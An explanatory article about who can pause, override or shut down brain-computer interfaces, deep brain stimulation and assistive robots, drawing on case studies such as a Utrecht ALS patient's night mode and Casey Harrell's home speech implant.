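# Who can stop an AI-assisted prosthesis, speech decoder or assistive robot: the user, the clinician or the operator?

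## What can be switched off, and by whom?

Some people with severe paralysis speak, type or handle objects through equipment that turns signals from the brain, eyes or muscles into words, cursor movements or robot movements. A brain-computer interface (BCI) does this with brain activity. Its electrodes usually sit on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside it, and a trained model called the decoder maps the recorded signals to the words or movements the person intended. Many newer systems add AI assistance, which is anything the software contributes beyond decoding, such as a language model that picks the most likely word or a program that guides a robotic arm towards a cup.

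Deep brain stimulation (DBS) uses implanted electrodes to send electrical pulses into the brain, chiefly to ease the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Conventional DBS delivers the same pulses all day, while adaptive DBS adjusts them to recorded brain activity. Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) explain in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* that the most notable activity used is a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second, which correlates with motor impairment. Assistive robots are a broader category. *A scoping review of gaze and eye tracking-based control methods* includes robotic arms, powered wheelchairs, exoskeletons and walking aids. People control them by joystick, voice, gaze, muscle signals or a brain–computer interface.

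Any of this equipment can do something that its user (the disabled person whose speech or movement it produces) did not intend, so somebody needs a way to stop it, but stopping it can also do harm. A woman in a trial run from the university hospital in Utrecht faced both risks at night. She had late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and she depended on a ventilator. In 2015 she received a brain-computer interface (BCI) implant. When she tried to tap the fingers of her right hand, the decoder registered a click, which she could use to spell words or call a care partner (the relative or paid assistant who helps a user and often starts the equipment). For more than three years the implant was her only way to attract a care partner's attention, according to *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic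 Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024).

A woman with late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis had an implanted brain-computer interface whose decoder worked well by day but not at night. In *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026) ran the decoder on 86 hours of recordings from 17 nights when she was not using the system. It registered 245 unintended clicks an hour, plus 13 false triggers an hour of a command that could open a window for calling a care partner. Leaving it on would have kept waking her and the people looking after her, but switching it off would have left her with no way to ask for airway suctioning or medication, because her eyes were taped shut against dryness. The researchers built a night mode that responded only to one slow, deliberate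 pattern of brain activity.

Each paper describes a single person, which is common in implant studies. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people across 28 long-term trials between 1998 and 2023.

### Where a stop can act

Mavrych and colleagues describe DBS, BCIs and speech implants as following the same sequence of sensing, decoding, and then stimulation or some other output. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech BCI used at home. Its decoder turns neural recordings of attempted speech into probabilities for each speech sound, a language model assembles the likeliest words, and the result appears on a screen or is spoken in a synthetic voice. A stop can act at any of these steps, and what the user loses depends on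 the step.

Disconnecting the electrodes stops every later stage. A less drastic option is a gate between the electrodes and the decoder. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proposal for a separate module that marks where intended speech begins and ends before the decoder processes its content. The user might open and close this gate with an attempted hand movement, which software can tell apart from attempted speech. Removing the language model leaves the decoder's own guesses, which are less accurate. The paper also reports the argument that, while decoding remains imperfect, a language model brings the output closer to what the user meant. This argument counters the view that the language model mainly interferes with the user's control.

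The last point of control is release. A user who reads each sentence before the voice speaks it can hold back a wrong one, but this slows the conversation. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) points out that with streaming speech, where sound comes out while the person is still attempting the sentence, a mistake may already have reached the listener, and the user then has to clarify it. A privacy setting that stops logging does not change what the voice says, and the same review treats data storage as a separate design decision from activation and release.

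Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Neurons to Conversation* that users perceive the system's output and adapt their brain activity to it, so removing one piece of software may alter the signals that reach the rest. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes start-stop controls and vetoes as candidate safeguards for private inner speech that have not yet been validated in spontaneous use.

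### Five kinds of stop

The smallest stop cancels one output and leaves the rest of the system running. For example, a user who sees that a decoded sentence is wrong can discard it before the system speaks it.

Pausing a function disables more but leaves the equipment running. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home robot that users steer with muscle signals from both arms. One spoken command switches "gesture mode" off, so that no gesture commands go to the robot, and another switches it back on.

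A user can also turn off the AI assistance and keep the decoder. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a robot follows a blend of the user's command and the software's, so turning off the assistance means setting the software's share to zero. Whether that helps depends on how well the person can manage alone. If their signals are too noisy, they gain control of a robotic arm but can't get it to go where they want.

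Shutting the system down stops all its functions until somebody restarts it. A care partner can do this by cutting the power. A flat battery in a DBS implant has the same effect without anyone giving a command.

Withdrawal is a permanent stop. In October 2022 the Utrecht researchers, in consultation with the user and her care partners, gave up the night mode because it had become unreliable, and by March 2023 she no longer used the implant at all. Withdrawal can also mean surgical removal of the device (explantation) or a company's decision to stop providing its software or spare parts. In 2020 the Utrecht team had given the user a new implanted transmitter with a full battery because, Vansteensel and colleagues write, it expected replacement units to become unavailable.

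### Who can give the command

Often, several people can stop the same device. *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports a laboratory test of a robotic arm in which participants with ALS had a "Pause/Cancel" button on the screen and trained staff could also interrupt the arm. The designers also made sure that the arm could not reach the participant, except in the one task that required it, scratching an itch. Outside a laboratory, even more people can stop a device.

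| Holder | Stops within reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Cancel, pause, sometimes turn off assistance or shut down | The Utrecht user could enter night mode with ordinary clicks (Leinders and colleagues) |
| Care partner | Pause, shut down | Her care partners could do the same on a touch screen |
| Clinician | Reprogram or switch off a device, sometimes remotely | van Stuijvenberg and colleagues list remote programming by physicians among possible sources of outside control over a speech BCI |
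| Researcher | Change the decoder's settings, interrupt a session, end a trial | The Utrecht team changed how long a pattern the night mode required |
| Operator (the company, laboratory or online service that runs the software) | Change any function, turn off assistance, withdraw the system | A company ends the online service that a synthetic voice depends on |
| Regulator | Restrict, suspend or end permitted use | The home user of Card and colleagues could run his BCI without researchers present only after a change to the trial's permission |
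| Software | Block an output, pause a function | The night mode ignored any brain pattern with the wrong timing |

Someone who can stop a device may not be able to override other people, that is, make their own command take effect over someone else's. A researcher's setting may block the user's "stop", or a care partner may restart what the user has paused. People with no authority over the device can also make an output ineffective by not believing it. As the Utrecht user's disease advanced, she could no longer reliably confirm with the corner of her mouth that she had meant to call, and her care partners grew unsure whether her calls were intentional. The implant could still send a call, but a call helps only if someone acts on it.

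### Why a factory emergency stop is a poor model

Some medical robots have the same kind of emergency stop button as industrial machines. *ARM-01*, a design for a robot that exercises a patient's arm, puts a mushroom-shaped button on the control cabinet that immediately cuts power to the motor drivers. This works if somebody can reach the button and a motionless machine does no harm. Neither is safe to assume for people who use prostheses, speech decoders or assistive robots.

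A paralysed user cannot press a button on a cabinet, so the stop command has to use a signal the person can still produce. Disease can take away these signals one after another. *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (2025) follows one man with ALS who lost his speech in August 2018. He used an eye tracker until October 2020, when his eye control began to fail. Muscle sensors and switches did not work for him. He then answered questions with his eyebrows, eyes or cheek muscles for a few years, until those movements also became inconsistent, and by March 2024 he had no muscle control left. He would eventually have lost the use of any stop control that relied on speech, eye movement or facial muscles. If the only remaining signal comes through the BCI, the stop command depends on the same decoder that may be producing the errors. The home robot's voice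 commands avoid this problem because speech recognition still works when the muscle sensors fail, but someone who cannot speak cannot use them.

Switching off one of these devices may leave a person unable to speak, move or call for help. Xing and colleagues argue that interrupting a function becomes a safety matter when it risks real clinical harm or leaves the person without an effective fallback.

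Losing DBS can cause bodily harm. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, part of the German Society of Neurology's guideline on Parkinson's disease, describes a potentially life-threatening syndrome that can appear within hours to days when long-standing stimulation fails. The patient becomes acutely immobile and feverish, adjusting medication alone does not help, and recovery depends on restarting the stimulation. The guideline describes the evidence as weak, mostly case reports and small series. In *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 210 people with DBS, 28 of whom had had a battery shut down. Most of the 28 had at worst a temporary deterioration in movement, but three needed intensive care. The paper reports this as 1.4% of all patients, but the rate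 among those whose batteries shut down, about one in nine, is a better measure of the risk from a shutdown. Three cases are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and the study excluded deliberate switch-offs for programming or experiments, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a short, supervised stop.

After a stop, these users need a safe state, meaning the condition that does the least harm, which need not be "off". Even in a clinic, a robot's sudden halt may injure the patient's foot, as *Effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy on ankle rehabilitation* warns. An arm holding a hot drink should probably keep its grip. For an adaptive stimulator, the safe state might be steady stimulation at an earlier setting, and for a communication implant, a reduced mode that can still summon help. No common standard specifies the safe state, and Xing and colleagues conclude that current evidence does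 not support a single rule for interrupting implanted BCIs of different designs.

### Five questions about one implant

*Volitional BCI*, a 2024 poster by Paschall, Beck and colleagues, defines volition as the ability to operate a BCI at will and in the manner of one's choosing, and proposes five questions about any design. Who determines whether the BCI is operational? Is that setting fixed, like an external switch, or does it change with the user's state? Does it depend on something the BCI itself decodes? Which functions does it cover? Does the user know when the system, or part of it, is on? The poster has no user data, but the Utrecht night mode shows what these questions can reveal.

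Either the user or a care partner could switch the mode on. Once on, it applied whether she was asleep or awake. Leinders and colleagues would have preferred software that recognised sleep automatically, which the poster calls passive querying, but their recordings could not support it.

She could wake the system only through the decoder. She had to attempt a hand movement for one cycle of her ventilator, about four seconds, rest for the next, and repeat this about eleven times, so a call took roughly a minute and a half. The mode blocked every function, since clicks did nothing until she had completed the sequence. With her eyes taped, she could not see a screen to check whether the mode was on, so she often made a test activation right after she or a care partner had started it.

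The call mode worked without error on 79% of 337 logged nights. False calls occurred on 8% of nights and missed calls on 15%. These figures probably overstate the system's reliability, because care partners stopped keeping the log in April 2022, while the mode stayed in use until October. By April it was already becoming hard to tell whether the user had meant to call.

The five questions don't cover what the user loses while the system is off, or whose wishes prevail when the people who can stop it want different things. Both issues came up in Utrecht when the researchers shortened the required sequence from eleven cycles to ten to reduce missed calls. Two false calls followed the next night, and the researchers went back to eleven because the user preferred to risk a missed call.

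## Who starts and stops a speech implant at home?

Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, speaks and uses a computer at his home in California through an implanted BCI. Once it is running, he can turn off most of its functions himself, but he can't turn it on. A care partner has to connect him, and for the first nine months after his surgery the trial's rules also required a researcher to be there.

Harrell is participant T15 in BrainGate2, a US trial of implanted electrodes for people with paralysis. When he joined in 2023, aged 45, he could move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, and few people could understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Wires connect the electrodes to two sockets on his skull, and cables connect the sockets to four computers on a wheeled cart. Card and colleagues know of no earlier speech BCI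 that a person used independently at home every day.

### Connecting and powering up

In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell and Card describe a typical morning. Once Harrell is in his wheelchair, his wife starts the computers, cleans the area around the sockets, swaps their caps for small recording units and plugs those into the machine. He then does about five minutes of calibration exercises. Harrell and his care partners told the researchers that daily setup takes about 20 minutes in all, and he has then used the system for up to 19 hours without further help.

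Card says in UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) that Harrell can use the system "whenever he wants". But he can use it only when someone who knows how to connect him is at home and willing. Harrell writes that his wife does a lot of unpaid work to support him, and the BCI adds a daily task. He also says that being able to look after their daughter again eases some of the burden on his wife.

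None of this depends on an outside company keeping a service running. Even the large language model that helps choose between candidate sentences runs locally, according to *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026). The research team can still change the software, and about 600 days after the surgery it replaced the speech decoder with a different kind of model. A reviewer asked whether Harrell had been able to practise with the new model first. In the accompanying *Peer Review File*, the researchers reply that they had not thought a training period necessary. They had already tested the model on recorded data and in research sessions, and they saw no drop in performance after the switch.

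### What Harrell can turn off

In ordinary use, the software monitors Harrell's brain activity and starts decoding, without a command, when it detects that he is trying to speak. Words appear on the screen as he goes. The sentence ends when he selects a "Done" button or after a six-second timeout. He then rates its accuracy and can have a synthetic voice speak it. He selects buttons by looking at them for half a second to a second.

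Because the voice is optional, a false detection usually only produces text on the screen. The decoder sometimes produced nonsense while Harrell was tired or asleep. The researchers counted 3,714 such "sentences", with at least five on 37% of days. They classed him as tired or asleep when the eye tracker had registered no gaze for at least two minutes. Harrell sometimes talks while outside the tracker's range, so some of the 3,714 may have been real speech.

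The supplement by Card and colleagues lists an "ability to disable speech detection", added on day 484, although the paper's main text describes the speech decoder as running continuously. By then Harrell had been using the system without researchers for about 200 days. The same update let him turn off the accuracy ratings. When ratings are on, the interface shows a rating screen after every sentence and returns to idle once he has chosen a rating. He told the researchers that he turns the ratings off three or four times a week, because his wheelchair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to talk quickly in an emergency.

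Cursor control has a simpler on-off switch, a button that Harrell looks at to start or stop it. A separate decoder turns his attempted hand movements into movements of the mouse pointer on his personal computer. He can also change the pointer's speed and how readily the decoder registers a click. The software pauses the pointer automatically when the eye tracker detects that he is looking at the BCI's own screen, so that stray movements and clicks don't reach his computer.

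Privacy mode only stops the system from saving data. A red border appears around the screen, but Harrell's words stay on the monitor, where anyone in the room can read them. When the mode is off, the system saves his data, which the team uses to train later decoders. The researchers added privacy mode on day 462. Going by their timeline, for the first six months of unsupervised use he could keep a conversation out of the research records only by not using the BCI for it.

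The BCI's interface also has a horn button for getting other people's attention. The button works only while the BCI is on, and on an average day of home use the BCI is off for more than 14 hours. Peracha and colleagues don't report how often he uses the horn or whether someone always hears it.

Harrell could almost fully shut the system down on his own by disabling speech detection, stopping the pointer and entering privacy mode, although the hardware would stay connected and powered. For much of the study, he lacked at least one of these options.

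| Control | Who holds it | Available from | What keeps running after its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on and off | Care partner (researchers before then) | Day 281 | Nothing, once the power is off |
| Start or stop the pointer | Harrell | Day 358 | Speech decoding |
| Privacy mode | Harrell | Day 462 | Decoding, display and voice |
| Disable speech detection | Harrell | Day 484 | Pointer and on-screen buttons |
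| Disable accuracy ratings | Harrell | Day 484 | Speech decoding |
| Press on-screen buttons with a mouse | Care partner | Day 563 | Depends on the button |
| Pause the pointer when he looks away | Software | Day 565 | Speech decoding |
| Horn | Harrell | No date published | Everything |

### When the eye tracker fails

Harrell normally works all his controls by gaze. The eye tracker can lose accuracy if he moves, if somebody shifts the monitor or if the light changes. Recalibrating it takes less than 30 seconds, and since day 364 he has been able to start this himself. But he normally selects the calibration button by gaze too, and he can't do that if the tracker is too inaccurate.

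The care partner's mouse is for this situation. The published descriptions mention no limit on which buttons the care partner can click with it. A care partner could presumably use it to turn off privacy mode, or to have the voice speak a sentence Harrell had decided to keep to himself. Nobody reports that this has happened. When the tracker isn't working, the mouse may also be the quickest way to give him back control, so removing it would be a poor way to protect him. A visible sign that someone else is operating the interface might be enough, though neither paper describes one.

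One reviewer listed the reliance on gaze as a limitation for people with late-stage ALS. The researchers answered that Harrell could run the entire interface with the brain-controlled pointer instead. He has had that option since day 486, but there is little evidence of how well it would replace eye tracking for him. Peracha and colleagues report that he controlled the BCI's interface entirely by eye tracking and used the brain-controlled pointer only for his personal computer. In the video demonstrating the alternative, he switches it on with his gaze.

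### The permission change on day 281

The trial of Harrell's implant runs under an investigational device exemption, the US Food and Drug Administration's permission to test an unapproved device in people. For the first 280 days, that permission let Harrell use the BCI only with a member of the research team present, which in practice meant two to four sessions a week. An amendment then let his care partners connect and disconnect him by themselves, and the researchers taught them how (NIH, *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, 2026). The researchers call the change a "Humanitarian Exemption" in their reply to reviewers, but the paper says only that the permission was modified.

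Harrell used the BCI on only 80 of the 256 days that the study covers before the amendment, and on 364 of the 397 days after it. On the days he used it, his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours. When days without use are included, the average rose from about 1.2 to about 8.7 hours a day.

The new permission was only part of the reason for this. On the same day, the team introduced software that started the system automatically, and without it care partners might not have managed even with permission. Harrell gained control of his personal computer on day 358 and then used it for about two hours a day. The hours also include time when the BCI was on but idle, such as while he was reading or watching a video. The number of days of use is better evidence of the permission's effect, because under the old rule he could not use the system on days when no researcher came. That rule kept the system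 off on far more days than anyone in his home did later.

The paper's abstract describes more than 3,800 hours of home use with no researchers present. That total appears to include the sessions before day 281, which a researcher had to attend. Subtracting them leaves about 3,500 unsupervised hours, which is still a lot for an experimental implant.

Harrell went without the BCI on 33 days after the amendment. The researchers treated his reasons as private and did not record them, though they suggest he may have been travelling or not wanted to use it. This was considerate, but the figures therefore can't show how often a technical fault or the lack of a care partner kept him from using it.

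### What he cannot do alone

Peracha and colleagues surveyed Harrell three times at six-month intervals. He rated his independence while using the system at 5 and 4 out of 5. His ratings for setup averaged 1, so he must have given the lowest possible answer every time. His answers to a question about relying on a caregiver to complete tasks averaged 2.3, but it is unclear whether a low score means more reliance or less. He commented that he "can do it all by myself" once a care partner has set the system up.

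He also needs somebody to take the equipment off. Cables connect him to the cart, and the system is too bulky to use outside his home, so he can't go out until a care partner has disconnected him. According to the supplement, care partners power the system off, and neither paper mentions a command Harrell could use to shut it down himself.

Neither paper identifies who restarts the system after a crash, nor does the supplement or the peer-review file. There is also no published count of crashes, typical recovery time or description of a restart button. The software had faults. On day 412, for example, the team fixed a major bug in the code that recalibrates the speech decoder in the background, and decoding improved immediately. If recovery means powering up the computers again, Harrell needs a care partner, and a crash that takes down the interface also disables the horn he would use to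 call one.

If the BCI crashed, he could fall back on the methods he used before he had it. He communicated at 6.8 words a minute through people who had learned to interpret his speech, and at 6.3 with a mouse controlled by head movements. He averages 56 through the BCI, so a crash would leave him with roughly an eighth of his usual speed, or less if his disease has since made the older methods harder. It would also interrupt much of his day, because he uses the BCI to send 20 to 30 short messages on a typical day, join video calls for work and tell his assistant what to do.

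### How far one household can be a guide

Harrell's circumstances favoured independent use. He has reliable eye movements, a wife who connects him every morning and a paid assistant. No researcher has to be in the room when he uses the implant, but the research team checked in with him twice a week, exchanged text messages with him between visits and built features at his request. A user who lived alone, or whose paid carers changed every few weeks, might get far fewer hours of use from the same equipment.

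The study also has no data from the caregivers who turn the system on. When a reviewer asked for their perspective, the researchers agreed that it would be valuable. They said that Harrell's care partners seemed very happy with the system, but that they were not enrolled in the trial and nobody had recorded their views. So the published evidence can't show how much of a burden the daily setup is for them, how long training took, or what happens when the usual person is ill.

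Card and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other people, diseases or kinds of electrode. But the case shows that a user can hold most of the stop controls on a speech BCI for months at home. A larger study that records failures as well as hours of use is needed to measure how often this arrangement fails.

### Would a wireless implant change who is in control?

Harrell would like his BCI to be portable and wireless, and several companies are developing implants with no socket in the skull. One of these implants, Connexus, sends its signals through intact skin to an external computer. Its maker, Paradromics (2026), announced in September that the first recipient, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, had used it to speak in real time. She chose her own words, answered a surgeon's questions and talked with her grandchildren by phone.

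An implant like this removes the cleaning and plugging in that Harrell's wife does each morning, but somebody still has to make sure that the external computer is on and the decoder is running. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, said of the participant, "She determines what she wants to say", but a person can choose her words without controlling when the system is on. The company says that the system "was activated for free speech" during the session, but does not say who activated it or how she could pause it. The participant had received the implant only in June, and an investigator was asking her questions, so the demonstration resembles Harrell's supervised sessions more than his later home use.

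A widely viewed video from Neuralink, another implant company, shows a man with ALS speaking to his wife in a reconstruction of his own voice. Daniel Zarhin (2026), in the Hebrew article *Musk's Chip Gave an ALS Patient His Voice Back*, argues that the real test takes years and that videos can't replace it. A clip of a conversation is also weak evidence about control, because someone out of shot may have started the system. Harrell's case can't show how Neuralink, or its competitor Synchron, divides the controls between user, care partner and company. For each implant, a useful answer would include whether the user can start it with nobody else in the room, and what the user can still do if the external computer fails.

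Wireless designs also remove a simple way to stop the system. A care partner can unplug Harrell's cables without knowing anything about the software. To stop a wireless system, someone has to know how to shut off the external computer, the wireless link or the power supply.

Harrell also wants a BCI that turns brain activity into a voice without producing text first. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Davis have translated the brain signals of a man with ALS directly into intelligible speech, though experts say the method still needs real-time tests and a fully implantable system. Direct speech could make conversation much quicker for Harrell, but he could no longer check a sentence before the voice speaks it.

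## Can users stop a decoder from saying what they did not mean?

A speech BCI can produce unintended words in three ways. It may decode inner speech, the words people say silently in their heads and mean to keep private. It may activate while the user is gesturing, listening or asleep. Or, when the user is trying to speak, its language model may turn an unclear signal into a fluent sentence with a different meaning.

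These failures need different remedies. Software that detects speech attempts can keep a private thought off the screen, but it can't fix a wrong word in a sentence the user attempted. Reading a sentence before the voice speaks it catches wrong words, but by then a private thought would already be on the screen.

### Private inner speech

Most speech BCIs record from motor areas, where the brain directs movements of the lips, tongue and jaw. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) reported in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* that inner speech also appears there, in a weaker form. The risk of a decoder voicing private thoughts had looked small in 2023, when Sankaran, Moses and colleagues argued in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* that such thoughts were highly unlikely to activate the brain's programs for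 these movements.

The study included four people with electrodes in the motor cortex: Harrell (T15), a woman with slowly progressing ALS (T12), a woman paralysed by a stroke (T16) and a man with ALS who could move only his eyes (T17). The participants attempted to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. Each word produced a similar pattern of brain activity in every condition, but the patterns were weaker for imagined words. In T12, a simple classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. Guessing would have been right 14.3% of the time.

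T12, Harrell and T16 then produced whole imagined sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of words wrong, depending on the person. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which only Harrell and T16 tried, the error rate was between 26% and 54%. More importantly for privacy, a decoder trained only on attempted speech, as current speech BCIs usually are, also decoded inner speech better than chance.

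Kunz and colleagues studied inner speech that nobody had requested by setting tasks that tend to prompt it. Two participants, Harrell and T16, counted coloured shapes on a screen while a decoder searched for number words. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the counting went on, even though the language model ignored the order of the numbers and so could not favour a rising count. When participants thought about something open-ended, such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, with no complete, intelligible sentences. A decoder is therefore more likely to leak a number that someone is silently rehearsing, such as a PIN, than a train of thought.

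The recordings also contained a signal that could prevent such leaks. Brain activity measured on many electrodes can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per measurement. Attempted words form a cluster of points in this space, and imagined words form a smaller cluster with much the same layout. The researchers call the direction from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other the "motor-intent" dimension, and a point's position along it helps to show whether the person is trying to speak. They mixed attempted and imagined words in random order to rule out slow drift in the recordings as the cause of the gap between the clusters. When they removed the motor-intent dimension from the data, the classifier recognised words about as well as before but more often confused attempted words with imagined ones. The gap was present even in T17, whose attempts to speak produced no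 visible movement.

One safeguard uses this difference by including examples of inner speech, labelled as silence, in a decoder's training data. On recorded data, the decoder remained accurate for attempted speech and produced very little output for inner speech, but the researchers did not test it in real time.

The other safeguard is for people who prefer inner speech because attempting to speak tires them. The software ignores their inner speech until it detects a keyword that they say in their head. When T12 tested this lock in real time, the software correctly detected whether T12 had used the keyword 98.75% of the time. That figure and its published margin of error are consistent with one mistake in 80 trials.

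A rate per trial can't predict the number of false unlocks in a day, and good performance during the day doesn't guarantee good performance at night, as the Utrecht implant showed. The 98.75% figure also combines missed keywords, which would leave T12 briefly unable to speak, with false unlocks, which could expose a thought. Once open, the lock doesn't distinguish between a sentence she wants to say and a stray remark to herself. The software also has to process inner speech continuously to find the keyword, so the lock controls only what the software outputs.

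In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) propose judging speech BCIs by whether the signals they decode carry communicative intent. Motor signals usually do, although they accept that evidence of inner speech in motor areas complicates this. Signals from the areas that represent meaning may not, because those areas are also active while a person watches a film or thinks privately. But Sankaran and Chiong oppose a ban on decoding meaning. People whose speech motor cortex has been damaged by a stroke or a form of ALS may have no other signals to use. They would have less natural protection than Harrell, so they would need a dependable lock more than he does.

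### Activation while the user is doing something else

A speech decoder has to learn to recognise when the user is not trying to speak, whether they are sitting quietly or doing something else. Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*. Two participants, one paralysed by a brainstem stroke and one with ALS, each had a sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain. One decoder converted their attempted speech into text, and another converted their attempted or imagined gestures into movements of an on-screen avatar. Each decoder was supposed to output "rest" when the participant was doing only the other activity.

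At first, the researchers trained "rest" only on periods when the participants were doing nothing. False activations were rare during real rest, with medians of 0.0% for the participant with ALS and 2.7% for the other. But when the participants spoke without gesturing or gestured without speaking, the decoder for the activity they weren't doing produced an output in a median of 30.6% and 76.0% of trials. Both medians fell to 0.0% after the researchers added speech recordings to the gesture decoder's training data and gesture recordings to the speech decoder's, labelled as rest.

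These medians pool the speech and gesture decoders, and they come from prompted trials with at most ten phrases and ten gestures. For the participant with ALS, the false activation rate could still be as high as 9.1% within the margin of error. In a small real-time test with the same participant, the speech decoder produced no false activations and the gesture decoder had an average false activation rate of 2.5%.

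A decoder can also fail by missing what the user meant to say. Decoders trained only on separate speech and gestures missed 14.5% and 34.9% of attempts when the two participants did both at once. Adding examples of simultaneous speech and gesture reduced these rates to 1.0% and 4.5%. Sankaran and colleagues cite an earlier speech detector that found 98% of attempted words, but that figure doesn't measure how often the detector would activate by mistake.

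Brosler et al. and Kunz et al. both recorded the unwanted activity and labeled it as rest or silence. This remedy should work best for activities that somebody has thought to record. Listening is an obvious activity to record. In T16, the classifier identified 92.1% of words she heard, compared with 80.0% of words she tried to say aloud, so a decoder might pick up someone else's side of a conversation. The nonsense sentences from Harrell's decoder suggest that sleep is another.

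### How a language model changes a sentence

When Harrell tries to speak, his decoder updates its probabilities for silence and 39 English speech sounds every 80 milliseconds. A language model searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for sequences that fit both the sounds and ordinary English. A larger model re-ranks the best candidates, and the highest-scoring one becomes the sentence.

Suppose his brain signals favour "bat" over "bath" by three to two, but the language model rates "I need a bath" as ten times as probable as "I need a bat". Multiplying these odds gives 20 to 3 in favour of "bath". (These numbers are invented, and real systems also adjust how much weight the language model gets.) "Bath" will usually be right, but it will be wrong for someone who wants a bat, and the sentence will look the same on the screen either way.

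Harrell rated his own sentences, and Card and colleagues published the totals. Of 183,060 sentences, 53.3% were fully correct as decoded, 12.9% were correct after he fixed them, and 26.1% were mostly correct. He rated the rest, almost 8% or about 14,000 sentences, as incorrect. The paper's headline figure of 92% "at least mostly" correct therefore includes the sentences he fixed.

The researchers asked him to rate strictly, so that "cat" for "cats" counted as an error. He told them he used "mostly correct" when at least about two thirds of the words were right. The 26.1% also appears to include sentences he had marked as having one word wrong. He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. The sentence is grammatical, and a listener can't tell which part is wrong.

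The newest decoder got 99.2% of words right in prompted tests, but this overstates how well the system does in conversation. Fatigue, faster speech, the topic and longer sentences all affected Harrell's everyday results. He often ran several sentences together, and a longer utterance has more chances to contain an error. Peracha and colleagues note that people can often get their meaning across in conversation without a perfect sentence. This is reasonable when the listener can ask again, but less reassuring for a decision about treatment, where one missing "not" would reverse the meaning of a mostly correct sentence.

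### What a veto costs

Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words. At his average rate of 56 words a minute, a sentence of that length takes about 11.5 seconds to say. Selecting a button by gaze takes 0.5 to 1 second, so a single confirmation adds roughly 4% to 9% to that time.

The full delay before the voice speaks is longer because the software recalculates the whole sentence after "Done" or the timeout. With the newer decoder, the recalculation takes a median of about 1.2 seconds for sentences under 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones. The table leaves out the time he needs to read the sentence and the optional accuracy rating.

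| Step | Time | Compared with saying the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One gaze confirmation | 0.5–1 s | 4–9% of an average sentence |
| "Done", final decoding of a short sentence, then "speak" | About 2.2–3.2 s | 19–28% of an average sentence |
| Waiting for the timeout instead of selecting "Done" | 6 s | 52% of an average sentence |
| Choosing a different whole sentence (average 9 words) | 18 s | Nearly twice as long |
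| Correcting word by word (average 18 words) | 46 s | More than twice as long |

Repairing a sentence takes more effort than rejecting one. In the final version of the correction screen, 59% of Harrell's attempts succeeded, meaning that he marked the sentence as correct afterwards, and the successful attempts took 62 seconds on average. In an earlier version, 40% succeeded, and those took 19 seconds on average. He evidently thought the extra time worthwhile for some sentences, although the typical repair was small. Across all the sentences he corrected, he changed about one word in eight.

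At those averages, correcting roughly 23,600 sentences would have taken him about 285 hours, while saying all 183,060 sentences took about 583 hours. The correction estimate is rough because the two papers cover slightly different periods, and it excludes failed corrections. But the time needed for corrections helps to explain why he left so many mostly correct sentences alone.

Saying the sentence again would take less time than most corrections. The first version of the interface offered only that, and it proved impractical.

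### When the voice can't wait

Harrell can reject a finished sentence before his synthetic voice speaks it. With a streaming voice, he could only cut the sentence short. Sankaran and Chiong put fluent speech at 150 to 200 words a minute. At that speed, even after he noticed a mistake, the voice would say another one to three words in the half-second to one second it takes to select a stop command by gaze. The command would stop further words but couldn't take back those already spoken, and any spoken correction would have to pass through the same decoder.

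Delaying the voice by a few words would leave time to catch some errors, but listeners would hear a lag and the user would have to check one phrase while attempting the next. A user might reasonably accept this in a medical appointment but not when joking with a friend.

### How much should the software guess?

Sankaran and colleagues think users should make this choice themselves and be able to change it with the situation. Their recommendations cover when the system decodes, which signals it uses and how it outputs the message. They want users to have a very reliable signal, separate from speech, for turning decoding on or off, opening menus and starting corrections. Users could also use it to confirm high-stakes messages, such as legal testimony. To repair errors, they suggest that the system offer likely alternatives, let the user spell a word, or combine evidence from several attempts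 at the same sentence.

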